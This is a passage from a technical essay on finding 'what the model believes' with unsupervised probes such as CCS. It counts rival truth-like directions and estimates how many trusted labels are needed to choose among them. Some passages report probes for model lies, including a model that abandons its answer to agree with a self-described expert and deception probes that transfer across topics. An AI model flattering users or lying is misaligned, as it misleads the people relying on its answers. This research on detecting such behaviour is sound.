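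Roger concluded that the models contain at least 20 perpendicular candidates for "what the model believes", and that choosing the right one would take more than the few bits Burns had in mind. Choosing one of 20 takes log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. But Roger had also found, in earlier unpublished experiments, that combinations of two such probes were often good probes themselves. If each of the 20 can be included or left out, choosing a combination takes 20 bits, because there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities. That is about a thousand times as many as in the ten-bit list Burns had thought manageable.

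Roger also found that the loss on new questions was sometimes above 0.20, which is worse than the loss of a probe that ignores its input. Probes with such high loss often gave "Yes" and "No" the same verdict on a new question, but still got the answer right because they scored the correct one higher. So a candidate from this search can pass the consistency checks on its training pairs and fail them elsewhere, even though its accuracy looks fine. The inventor who replied was not much concerned, since an unsupervised method can always include the new questions in its training data.

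Roger also found that adding words such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much worse on the last layer of GPT-J, but did not do the same to supervised probes. CCS held up better eight layers earlier. The last layer of a text predictor mainly has to encode what comes next, which may have little to do with whether the preceding statement was true. Searching at a different layer or position in the text may therefore return a different list of candidates, even in the same model.

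### Twenty features or twenty copies

Perpendicular directions sound independent, and Roger's summary describes the 20 probes as "using completely different information". In the discussion under the post, a commenter gave an example in which this is false. Take a single number X that varies a lot, and write it into n coordinates with a little noise in each:

x_i = X + ε_i, for i = 1, …, n

The n coordinate axes are perpendicular, and a probe that reads any one coordinate recovers X almost perfectly, so there are n perpendicular, accurate probes for a single feature. Roger answered with a simpler case, where every true statement is at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, …, −1). A probe along any axis then classifies perfectly, and all the probes classify each statement the same way.

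In this case, Recursive CCS can succeed for 1 round or for n rounds on the same data, depending on which direction each round finds. If the first round finds the diagonal direction, which weights every coordinate equally, removing it leaves nothing to find and the search stops there. If the first round finds the first axis instead, n − 1 equally good axes remain for later rounds.

Perpendicular probes can't all lie close to the same direction, however. If t is any direction of length 1, the squared similarities of 20 perpendicular probes to it add up to at most 1:

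(w₁ · t)² + (w₂ · t)² + … + (w₂₀ · t)² ≤ 1

Their typical similarity to t is therefore at most about 0.22. A probe that overlaps only slightly with the truth direction can still give the right answers if little else varies along the rest of the probe's direction. Results from Fry and colleagues are consistent with this. Several other loss functions produced probes about as accurate as CCS, though their similarity to the CCS direction was only around 0.15.

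The later paper *From Directions to Cones* (2025) builds the overlap into its definition of a feature by treating truth as a cone and counting the whole cone as one concept. The cone contains every combination of several perpendicular directions with weights that are zero or positive. If a feature is defined this way, Roger's million combinations would be a single candidate, provided they behave alike.

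Roger had an argument against redundancy. He calculated the average activation vector of the true statements and that of the false ones, and took the difference:

Δ = μ_true − μ_false

When he then removed this one direction from the activations, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50 percent. He reasoned that if one direction contains everything a linear probe can extract about truth, the data is not redundant, and the 20 directions only show that CCS is bad at finding the one that matters. The CCS inventor interpreted the same result more hopefully, as a sign that there is only one truth-like feature.

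Neither conclusion follows, because the collapse is close to a mathematical certainty. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average vector. Most losses used to train probes are convex. Equal averages rule out a better predictor because, with a convex loss, a linear predictor does at least as badly on the actual vectors as it would if each vector were replaced by its class average. When the averages are equal, every replaced vector is the same, so the predictor can only make a constant guess.

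Removing Δ makes the two averages equal, because the whole difference between them lies along Δ. This happens with any two-way label on any data, however many directions carry the information. In the commenter's example, Δ is the diagonal, and removing it removes all n copies at once. CCS relies on this effect in its first step, where subtracting the two group averages stops a linear probe from detecting "Yes" and "No".

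This result is not quite guaranteed, because accuracy is not a convex loss. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which introduced removal along Δ, notes that a few outliers can pull an average away from most of the points. Suppose that true statements score 1, 1, 1 and −3 in some direction and false ones score −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both groups average zero, but a cut at zero still classifies three quarters of the statements correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that even when the averages are equal, a linear score can rank members of one class above members of the other more often than chance. The fall to 50 percent in Roger's experiment therefore shows that outliers were not a serious problem in his data, but it doesn't help to count features.

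Finding Δ also requires knowing which statements are true. The CCS inventor suggested using CCS to sort the statements into two groups, then taking the difference between the groups' average activations. If CCS's mistakes were random, this would give a shorter vector in the same direction as Δ. But its mistakes depend on the activations, so the result would probably tilt towards whatever feature CCS had already found, even if it was the wrong one.

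Roger's experiments still show that CCS does not find a uniquely good direction, and that a repeated search may still be finding good directions after 20 rounds. The redundancy example shows that a single feature could produce that many directions, but not that the real models had only one such feature. Settling this would require comparing the probes' answers question by question, which Roger's experiments did not do. Two probes that score 92 and 91 percent could disagree on anywhere from 1 to 17 percent of questions, so their scores alone don't show whether they are distinct candidates, meaning ones whose answers differ on a non-negligible share of the inputs that matter.

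There is some evidence both for and against a single truth feature shared across tasks. Roger found that one CCS probe trained on all the datasets did almost as well as separate probes trained on each, which suggests a shared feature. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Orgad and colleagues in which probes transferred between similar tasks but failed across very different ones. Orgad's group concluded that models encode several notions of truthfulness.

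Burns had wanted each new feature to be uncorrelated with the earlier ones, while Recursive CCS only makes the weight vectors perpendicular. The two conditions differ whenever the activations vary more in some directions than in others. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how the coordinates vary together, the conditions are

perpendicular: w₁ · w₂ = 0

uncorrelated: w₁ · Σw₂ = 0

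Requiring zero correlation would eliminate the copies in the commenter's example, which are almost perfectly correlated, but it would also eliminate the rival. If two yes-or-no features are each "yes" half the time and agree on a fraction a of the questions, their correlation is 2a − 1. Truth and human belief might agree on 98 percent of ordinary questions, which would make their correlation 0.96. A search that has found human belief therefore can't return truth if the next feature must have zero correlation with the first. At best it returns the part of truth that human belief doesn't predict, which is tiny on ordinary questions.

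So the perpendicular condition is too weak and the uncorrelated one too strong, at least on ordinary data. The proposal needs a condition in between, under which the second feature may agree with the first on almost all inputs but not on all of them.

### Scoring all directions at once

In November 2025, Schouten and Bloem replaced the whole CCS procedure with a standard problem in linear algebra. An ideal direction w gives the two halves of a pair opposite scores, so w · x⁺ = −(w · x⁻), and the two scores cancel when added. Directions with little variation also pass that test, as we saw. Schouten and Bloem therefore ask for consistency relative to how much the activations vary along w. They take the squared sum of the two scores, subtract the squares of the separate scores, and add up the result over all pairs. Most of the terms cancel, and with the sign reversed so that higher is better,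 this leaves

score(w) = −2 Σ_i (w · x_i⁺)(w · x_i⁻), where w has length 1

A pair with scores of 3 and −3 adds 18 to the total. Scores of 0.1 and −0.1 add only 0.02, and scores of 3 and 3 subtract 18. The single product therefore rewards scores that are both opposite and large, which CCS does with two terms.

Finding the best w is an eigenproblem, which a computer solves exactly and without a random start. The solution is a full set of perpendicular directions called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue equal to its score. The first eigenvector has the highest score of any direction, the second has the highest score of any direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. Recursive CCS would, in effect, return these same directions if it used this score and found the exact optimum in every round.

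Fry and colleagues had proposed nearly the same formula two years earlier. To find out what CCS optimizes, they designed a simpler loss that balances how far apart the two halves of a pair are along w against how far their sum is from zero.

L = (λ − 1) · average of (w · (x⁺ − x⁻))² + λ · average of (w · (x⁺ + x⁻))²

At λ = 0 only the separation counts, so the best direction is the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. Burns and colleagues had already tried this as a simpler substitute for CCS. It averaged 70.1 percent in their tests, against 71.2 for CCS. At λ = ½, the algebra reduces to Schouten and Bloem's score, apart from sign and a constant factor. Fry and colleagues found that a well-chosen λ beat CCS by about four points, but they needed labels to choose λ.

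Schouten and Bloem also have a version that divides by the variation instead of subtracting it. For each direction, it adds the two scores in each pair, squares that sum, and totals the squares over all pairs. It then divides this total by the sum of the squares of all the individual scores. The ratio is 0 when the two halves of each pair always get opposite scores, 1 when their scores are unrelated, and 2 when they are identical. The directions it returns are uncorrelated with each other over the data, so this version matches Burns's suggestion more closely, though with the drawback described above.

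On the nine datasets tested with Llama-2-7b, both versions matched CCS almost exactly wherever CCS was reliable. On the others, they usually scored between CCS's best and worst runs. On SNLI, for example, the subtracting version scored 82 percent, while CCS ranged from 49 to 90 percent depending on its starting point.

The list of eigenvalues, or spectrum, contains information that a single CCS run discards. On the Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue was clearly larger than the rest, which suggests that the two halves of each pair differ in one main way. On COPA the spectrum was flatter, and two eigenvalues stood out. On SNLI it was even more spread out. Schouten and Bloem saw these diffuse spectra on the same datasets where CCS gave different results from different starting points. Someone without labels could therefore treat a diffuse spectrum as a warning that several features are competing.

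A clear first eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that the top direction represents a single feature. Truth and human belief differ in the same way between the halves of nearly every pair, so they could combine into one strong direction. Redundant copies of a feature can also combine into one direction, which is helpful if they really are copies.

### When the first direction is the wrong one

COPA illustrates the whole proposal on a small scale. Each question describes an event and asks which of two options is more likely to be its cause or effect. For example, one question asks whether a bar closed because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. Each contrast pair is the same question answered with "choice 1" and with "choice 2". CCS scored 55 percent in its median run, little better than guessing, but its best run reached 68 percent, so the model seemed to contain relevant information.

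Schouten and Bloem read the questions on which the first eigenvector gave the most extreme scores and found that it tracked whether an option was unpleasant. After "The host served dinner to his guests", the option that the guests went hungry scored 3.2 and the option that they were gracious scored −2.3. After "A man cut in front of me in the long line", confronting him scored 2.3 and smiling at him −2.9. The sensible option is pleasant in the first example but unpleasant in the second, so sentiment is nearly useless for picking the answer. On questions with no such contrast, for example whether pushing the gas pedal made the car accelerate or its door open, the scores were close to zero.

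The second eigenvector was 70 percent accurate on COPA. The version Burns and colleagues used has only 500 questions, so the eigenvector's lead over the best CCS run is not meaningful, but its accuracy is far too high to be the result of guessing.

Principal components show how much can depend on the choice. Schouten and Bloem measured the accuracy of the five components along which the differences vary most, using some activations from the answer and others from the period after it.

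| Dataset | Token | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | answer | 87% | 58% | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| COPA | answer | 54% | 71% | 52% | 60% | 50% |
| RTE | answer | 49% | 68% | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| Cities | period | 51% | 97% | 58% | 46% | 59% |
| Amazon reviews | period | 53% | 92% | 49% | 54% | 50% |
| Comparisons | period | 56% | 52% | 56% | 94% | 55% |

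The first component works on the film reviews. On COPA and on RTE, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the first component is close to chance and the second is right about 70 percent of the time. One bit is enough to choose the second component over the first, and that choice raises accuracy by 17 points on COPA, 19 on RTE and 46 on statements about cities. On the comparisons, the useful component is the fourth, and picking one of five takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits.

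A better score can sometimes supply those bits without labels. On the last three rows of the table, Schouten and Bloem's top eigenvector reached 99, 93 and 93 percent. The principal components probably failed there because they favor directions with high overall variation, which the new score corrects for. The new score did not help on COPA or RTE, where the top eigenvector reached 53 and 50 percent. On COPA at least, the two options also differ in sentiment, and nothing in an unsupervised score favors plausibility over sentiment.

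A person could use ordinary labels to choose between the two components on COPA, but would probably need more than one. If the components made mistakes independently, they would disagree on about half of the questions, and the second would be right on about two thirds of those.

However, COPA is an easy case. Sentiment is almost unrelated to the right answer, so the sentiment direction separates cleanly from the second direction, and people can answer the questions on which the two disagree. COPA's labels record what people find plausible, so the second direction could equally well represent human belief instead of truth, and nothing in the dataset would distinguish these two possibilities.

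The choice of contrast pairs can also bring out a rival that would otherwise stay invisible. Schouten and Bloem took sentences about cities and varied both the country and whether the sentence contained "not". They then solved for all the contrasts together and found three perpendicular directions in Llama-2-7b that mattered. For Paris, the directions sort the sentences like this:

| Sentence | Is the sentence true? | Is it true without the "not"? | Is it affirmative? |
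|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | yes | yes |
| Paris is not in France. | no | yes | no |
| Paris is in Spain. | no | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Spain. | yes | no | no |

The middle column describes a truth-like feature, whether the underlying claim is true regardless of negation. This feature matches truth on affirmative sentences, so no number of affirmative labels could separate the two. A probe that had learned it would classify true negated sentences as false and false ones as true, which is what Poulis and colleagues saw in the early layers of their models. One labeled sentence containing "not" is enough to tell the two features apart.

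## How many candidates are really different

Roger's 20 directions could amount to anywhere from one candidate to 20, depending on how often they classify inputs differently. Researchers can measure this without labels by running all the probes on the same inputs and comparing the outputs.

### Counting by disagreement

First, all the probes need the same orientation. Two probes that disagree on 98 percent of a broad set of inputs are almost certainly one feature with opposite ends marked "true", so one of them should be flipped. Then, for each pair of probes, we calculate

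d(A, B) = inputs on which A and B give opposite answers / all inputs

Finally, we sort the probes into as few groups as possible while keeping any two probes in the same group from disagreeing more often than some threshold. The number of groups is the number of distinct candidates.

Suppose six probes answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Probes A and D differ on 20 of them. B differs from A on one question, and C differs from A on two. Likewise, E differs from D on one, and F differs from D on two. These six differences are all on separate questions outside the 20. The table gives the number of disagreements for each pair.

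| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 | 20 | 21 | 22 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 22 | 23 | 24 |
| D | 20 | 21 | 22 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 21 | 22 | 23 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| F | 22 | 23 | 24 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

With a threshold of 5 percent there are two groups, ABC and DEF, and one bit is enough to choose between them. With a threshold of 1 percent there are four groups (AB, C, DE and F), and with 25 percent there is only one. A threshold of 2 percent is awkward, because A is close enough to both B and C, but B and C are too far from each other. If a probe could join a group by being close to any one member, a chain of small differences could put two probes that disagree on a third of the inputs into the same group.

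The choice of inputs matters just as much. Without the 20 questions that separate A from D, no pair disagrees on more than 4 of the remaining 80, so all six probes form one group at the 5 percent threshold. They also form one group if we add 900 easy questions that all six answer identically to the original 100, because A and D then disagree on only 2 percent. If A tracks human belief and D tracks truth, they would fall into one group on an ordinary benchmark. The count should therefore use the kind of questions people want to ask the model, and the threshold should depend on how harmful a wrong answer to them would be.

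An angle can partly replace the table if it takes into account how the activations vary. Ying and colleagues used this version of cosine similarity, where Σ is again the covariance matrix:

cos_Σ(A, B) = (w_A · Σw_B) / √((w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B))

When researchers trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, the correlation between two probes' scores explained 98 percent of the variation in how well they transferred. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56 percent. The activations had 8,192 entries but varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions, so most of what cosine similarity compares has little effect on the probes' answers.

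Two probes with highly correlated scores can still classify some inputs differently. If the scores follow a normal distribution centered on the cut-off, two probes with correlation ρ disagree on a fraction arccos(ρ)/π of the inputs, which is about 6 percent even when ρ is 0.98. Scores for true and false statements often form two clusters instead, so counting disagreements directly is safer.

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) measured how often CCS gave the same answer as the first principal component of the differences, which ignores consistency. Two methods with accuracies a and b that make errors independently agree on a fraction ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the questions, or 82 percent if both are 90 percent accurate. CCS and the principal component agreed more often than independent errors would produce on every model and dataset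 tested, so they probably rely on much of the same information, although the comparison covers only two methods.

### What consistency rules out

The same researchers proved that passing the CCS checks is almost no evidence of what a probe tracks. Their first theorem starts with any yes-or-no property of a question, such as "the question has an even number of words", which is false of "Are cats mammals?"

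1. Let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Define a probe that outputs p⁺ = h for the "Yes" text and p⁻ = 1 − h for the "No" text.
3. Its consistency loss is (h + (1 − h) − 1)² = 0.
4. Its confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is always 0.
5. The answer CCS reads off is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is (h + h)/2 = h.

This probe has a perfect loss, but it sorts questions by their number of words. The same construction works for every possible labeling of a set of questions. A set of 100 questions has 2¹⁰⁰ labelings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), and all of them satisfy CCS perfectly, so consistency alone doesn't narrow the candidates. Choosing among them takes 100 bits, as many as answering every question by hand.

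Real probes never output exactly 0 or 1, so a second theorem covers imperfect ones. For any probe and any labeling, there is another probe that gives the desired answers with the same loss. It is built by replacing both of the original probe's probabilities with 1 minus their value wherever its answer differs from the desired one. For example, outputs of 0.96 and 0.05 become 0.04 and 0.95. Their sum was 0.01 above 1 and is now 0.01 below, so the consistency loss doesn't change. The confidence loss doesn't change either, provided it treats closeness to 0 and closeness to 1 alike. The original CCS loss rewards only closeness to 0, and Farquhar and colleagues corrected this before proving the theorem.

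Both theorems show that such probes exist as mathematical functions. The researchers acknowledge that this doesn't show that a linear probe can compute them or that training would find them. But on a small dataset, requiring the probe to be linear rules out few candidates. Suppose each vector has 4,096 entries and there are 100 contrast pairs. To give one half of each pair a chosen score and the other half the opposite score, the probe must meet 200 requirements, and it has 4,096 weights to do it with. Barring coincidences, it can produce every labeling except all-yes and all-no, which subtracting the group averages rules out. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) write in *Truth-value judgment in language models* that having fewer data points than dimensions is quite common.

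With 10,000 pairs, a linear probe can match only a tiny share of the possible labelings, and any labeling it matches because of chance patterns in the data will fail on new questions. So the narrowing that Burns hoped for has to depend on which properties the model represents simply enough for a linear probe to read and strongly enough for an unsupervised search to find.

### Directions for combinations of features

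Farquhar and colleagues tested what the search finds when a strong but irrelevant feature is present. They gave film reviews to Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, and formed contrast pairs by ending each text with "positive" or "negative". They then added "Banana" after a random half of the pairs and "Shed" after the rest. The unsupervised methods fell to 50 percent accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many CCS runs instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

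At first this looks impossible. Both halves of a pair end in the same extra word, so a probe that detected "Banana" would give both halves the same probability and fail the consistency check. In discussing the result, the researchers explained that the probe had learned the combination from the first theorem:

| Text ends with | "Positive"? | "Banana"? | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | yes | yes | 1 |
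| negative. Banana | no | yes | 0 |
| positive. Shed | yes | no | 0 |
| negative. Shed | no | no | 1 |

The two halves of each pair get opposite outputs, and the final answer is 1 for every "Banana" question and 0 for every "Shed" question. But no weighted sum of the two middle columns gives the last column, because if we draw the four cases as the corners of a square, the 1s are at opposite corners and no straight line separates them from the 0s. A linear probe can succeed only if the model has computed the combination and represents it along its own direction.

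Subtracting the group averages removes the difference between "positive" and "negative", but it doesn't remove this direction, because the combination has the same average, one half, in both groups. The truth of an answer has the same structure. "Are cats mammals? Yes" is true if the word at the end matches the right answer, and CCS works only because the subtraction preserves this match too. Further normalization to remove the banana feature could therefore easily remove truth as well.

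The researchers said they had seen directions like this in unpublished plots. They guessed that models often store two features together with their combination, because later layers can then compute any yes-or-no function of the two with a weighted sum. A skeptical reader replied that it would be shocking if this held in general. The reader argued that a probe trained on one feature while another stayed fixed should then often fail when the other changed, but that this usually doesn't happen. The researchers thought the single feature would normally be more prominent than the combination, and they didn't claim that the pattern always holds.

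If models did this for every combination, ten yes-or-no properties of a question would yield 1,023 (2¹⁰ − 1) different candidates. Models probably do it for far fewer combinations, but a search can still return more candidates than the model has features.

### A few viewpoints or hundreds

Burns expected a short list of candidates because he thought few viewpoints would help a model predict text on an arbitrary question. The list might contain human belief, the knowledge of a well-intentioned superhuman AI and that of an ill-intentioned one. A critic argued in December 2022 that language models are so good at role-play that they would capture much of the diversity of human opinion. The critic imagined hundreds of candidates, including a superhuman anarcho-syndicalist and a superhuman banal liberal, which would disagree in complicated, overlapping ways. He conceded that the model's own knowledge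 might have a stronger signal than the others, but wanted to see experiments.

Farquhar and colleagues sided with the critic, arguing that a model predicts internet text better if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people. They added in discussion that a very capable model could also simulate other capable agents, including one almost identical to itself but wrong about the point in question. Ordinary labels could easily rule out a superstitious speaker, but not that agent.

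Their experiments show that a search can return something like a character's opinion. When the prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies and then gave her view of a film review, the unsupervised methods predicted her view instead of the review's sentiment. The researchers point out that the probe may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, the prompt didn't include Alice's view of the final text, but its earlier examples showed her sorting texts by topic and giving wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her answers on company texts while doing well on other topics.

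Stories about mistaken characters provide cleaner evidence. In a 2024 experiment described by Schouten and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues gave models short stories in which the main character's belief could differ from the facts. Linear probes could accurately recover both the character's belief and the facts. So even fairly small models represent at least two truth-like features, which give different answers when the character is mistaken.

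None of this evidence shows that there are hundreds of candidates. Farquhar's group also looked for cases where CCS found the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, but got only inconsistent, inaccurate probes. Most of the group remained at least 90 percent confident that CCS could discover other entities' beliefs, but they admitted they had no solid evidence that there are more than a few knowledge-like features.

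The two sides may be counting different things. Burns's argument is about what a model computes for a random question that doesn't suggest a particular speaker, while the critics count every viewpoint that some prompt could bring out. A model could have thousands of viewpoints with only two or three active on any given set of questions. It could even use a single direction for "what the current speaker would say", and the answers that direction encodes would change with the speaker.

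The number of candidates also matters less than it seems to. Choosing among 300 takes about 8.2 bits, less than the ten bits Burns thought manageable. Most simulated speakers are wrong about something people can check. The long list would be a serious problem if many of the simulated speakers were well informed, or if the search returned some candidates but missed the truth feature.

### Whether truth directions are shared

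Negation gives the clearest example of a count that depends on the inputs. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, modelled the activation vector of a statement on topic i as

a ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ_i is the average vector for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones, so it matches the rival that Schouten and Bloem found in their sentences about cities. In LLaMA3-8B, t_G separated true from false statements almost perfectly for both kinds of statement, while t_P scored close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. The two directions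 therefore look like one candidate when the data contain only affirmative statements, and adding negated statements separates them.

A probe trained only on affirmative statements finds the sum t_G + t_P. On negated statements, true and false differ along t_G − t_P, so the separation the probe achieves there is proportional to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If the two directions are equally strong, the probe can only guess. If t_P is stronger, the probe ranks false statements above true ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports the second case in OLMo 2 and Apertus, two base models (models without later training as assistants). A probe trained on simple statements about cities scored false negated statements more than one standard deviation above true ones. Other probes separated true from false negated statements perfectly, so the models represented the information and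 the first probe had picked up the rival direction.

The rival is probably common. Bürger and colleagues found the same pair of directions in several other models of up to 27 billion parameters. Their general direction also worked on German sentences and on statements joined by "and" or "or". *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) shows that a negation direction taken from English text can flip the polarity of sentences in other languages. The rival's strength may depend on whether a model was trained to follow instructions. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) tested CCS on matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models and found more stable behavior under negation in models with such training.

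Bürger and colleagues looked for a third truth direction and found no significant one, though they claim only that there are at least two. Their test was very unlikely to find the human-belief feature because it used mostly simple, uncontroversial facts, on which human belief matches the truth. It also averaged the activations over all the true statements on a topic and over all the false ones, which would hide any difference between human belief and truth.

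Probes trained on different tasks, by contrast, seem at first to find different directions. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven datasets to predict whether a model's own answer was correct. Most pairs of probes had cosine similarities below 0.5 and transferred poorly. Probes for general factual questions transferred to one another, while those for biology and arithmetic stayed isolated. Neither training on the other six tasks together nor searching for the best combination of their six directions solved the transfer problem. *Correctness Is a Direction* found similarities no higher than 0.31 between three tasks in five models of up to 8 billion parameters.

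A similarity of 0.31 is still far more than chance would produce in a space with thousands of dimensions. Low similarity also doesn't prove that two probes disagree, though the poor transfer in Azizian's experiments does show a real difference. That difference may not be about truth, because a model's chance of answering correctly is a different property from the truth of a statement someone else has written. The chance of answering correctly depends on the model's confidence and the question's difficulty, and signs of these could easily vary between recalling a name and doing a sum.

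Ying and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. Their probes for five ordinary kinds of statement, from definitions to ethics, transferred well to one another but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the user expects false statements and the researchers count a true one as a lie. Training on all of these together produced a direction that worked well on every kind. Probes can therefore fail to transfer even when a shared direction exists, because a probe trained on one task can mix the shared direction with one specific to that task.

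But this shared direction can't be the truth feature. In the dishonest-person set, it has to score true statements as lies, so it tracks something closer to "this is what the situation calls for". A probe for literal truth would have scored near 0 on that set. Someone looking for the direction that works on the most datasets could easily choose this one by mistake.

Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe for deception transferred perfectly between history, geography and science, but it may have learned the template that all the lies shared.

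Another candidate is "true given the preceding text", which differs from "true given the facts as the model represents them" when that text contains a falsehood. Schouten and colleagues measured how probes on models of 7 and 13 billion parameters responded when other sentences came before a statement, and found that the probes followed neither candidate consistently. For one supervised probe on Llama-2-7b, the average probability of a supported conclusion was 0.50 with no premises, 0.92 with the supporting premises presented as correct and 0.60 with them presented as incorrect. Replacing the premises with random characters moved the probability about half as much as the real premises did. For probes trained without premises, irrelevant text often had as much effect as relevant text. Adding an irrelevant sentence could therefore change the number of groups in a disagreement table.

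The number of distinct candidates could also change with training. In the base versions of two Llama models, Ying's probes for factual and other ordinary truths scored 0.74 on lies told to please a user, but in the chat versions they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Two candidates that are nearly the same in a base model may therefore become distinct after developers train it as an assistant.

None of these studies counts the distinct candidates in a current frontier model. The largest models they examined, Chinchilla and Llama-3.3-70B, have 70 billion parameters, and most of the others have fewer than 15 billion. The studies also don't report how often each pair in a long list of candidates disagrees, even for a small model. Whether there are a few distinct candidates or hundreds is therefore still disputed.

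## How many trusted labels a choice needs

Suppose a search has returned eight distinct candidates, and one of them is the truth feature. Identifying it takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, which could require three labels or several thousand, depending on which questions people label and how often the labels are wrong.

### Well-chosen questions and random ones

The ideal question splits the eight candidates evenly, with four indicating yes and four indicating no. One error-free label then eliminates four. A second label, on a question that splits the remaining four evenly, leaves two, and a third leaves one. With questions like these, choosing among K candidates takes log₂ K labels (rounded up), so a list of 1,024 takes only ten.

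Questions that split the list evenly may not exist, however. If each of the seven rivals goes wrong only on its own topic, every question that produces a disagreement separates just one rival from the rest, so ruling out all seven takes seven labels. A list of 1,024 would take 1,023.

People might instead label questions drawn at random. A rival that differs from truth on a share d of inputs survives one random label with probability 1 − d, and n labels with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of the K − 1 rivals survives is no more than the sum of their separate chances. To keep that sum at or below δ, we need

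n ≥ ln((K − 1)/δ) / (−ln(1 − d))

With eight candidates, d at 5 percent and 95 percent confidence (δ = 0.05), this comes to 4.94 / 0.0513, or 96.3, so 97 labels are enough. Any one rival differs from truth on only about five of the 97 questions, so the other labels don't help rule it out. The table gives the number of random labels needed in other cases, also at 95 percent confidence.

| Share of inputs on which each rival differs from truth | 2 candidates | 8 candidates | 1,024 candidates |
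|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 23 | 45 |
| 5% | 59 | 97 | 194 |
| 1% | 299 | 492 | 988 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,940 | 9,922 |

Burns thought that ten remaining bits (1,024 candidates) would be little worse than three (8 candidates), and the table supports this, since the larger set needs only twice as many labels. How often a wrong candidate differs from truth matters far more. Ruling out one that differs on one input in a thousand takes about fifty times as many labels as ruling out one that differs on one in twenty.

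These numbers are for the case where people can label every question that comes up. If they skip the questions they can't answer, the labeled sample will contain fewer inputs on which truth and human belief differ. If it contains none, d is zero for the rival that tracks human belief, and no number of labels is enough to distinguish it from truth.

Running the candidate features on unlabeled inputs requires no labels, so people can label only the questions on which the candidates disagree. This might reduce the number of labels needed from 97 to about three, provided that people can find those questions and get trusted answers to them.

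### When some labels are wrong

Eliminating every candidate that contradicts a label works only if the labels are perfect. If 1 percent of labels are wrong, the truth feature matches all 97 labels with probability 0.99⁹⁷, or 38 percent. It is therefore better to count how many labels each candidate matches and keep the one with the most. Only inputs on which the candidates disagree affect this choice.

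Suppose two candidates are left, people label only disagreement inputs, and each label has an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong. A single label then chooses the wrong candidate 10 percent of the time. With three labels, the wrong candidate wins if at least two are wrong, which has probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 percent. With five labels it is 0.9 percent, and with seven 0.3 percent.

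Errors also reduce the information in each label. A label that is wrong 10 percent of the time carries at most 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, where H is the binary entropy from the first section. Choosing among eight candidates almost without error then takes at least six labels instead of three, even if every question splits the remaining candidates evenly.

All of this depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that every label comes from one textbook, which has a 10 percent chance of repeating a common misconception about the whole topic. If it does, every label matches the human-belief feature. Otherwise, every label is right. Each label still has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, but now the final choice does too, whether it is based on three labels or 500. Labels that could all fail for the same reason should count as roughly one label, so five answers from five unrelated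 experiments are much stronger evidence than five from one book.

Labelers who share a mistake can also be wrong on most of the disagreement inputs, as in the 20-to-0 case. This table gives the chance of choosing the wrong candidate when errors are independent but have different rates.

| Error rate on disagreement inputs | 1 label | 3 labels | 5 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | below 0.1% |
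| 40% | 40% | 35% | 32% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 98% |

More labels help when the labelers' error rate is below 50 percent, though only slowly at 40 percent. Above 50 percent, each extra pair of labels makes the wrong choice more likely. Someone who sees only the labels can't tell which case applies, because a large majority for one candidate looks the same whether the labelers are mostly right or mostly wrong.

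### The theory behind narrowing first and labeling second

The idea of using unlabeled data to narrow the possibilities and labels to choose among them comes from semi-supervised learning, the study of how to learn from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Castelli and Cover worked out a simple case in the mid-1990s, and Sinha and Belkin restate it in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*.

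The data come from two overlapping clouds of points, one for each class. The learner knows the shape of both clouds but doesn't know which class each belongs to or what share of the points it contains. With u unlabeled and l labeled examples, the learner's error rate exceeds the lowest achievable rate by

O(1/u) + exp(−Dl + o(l))

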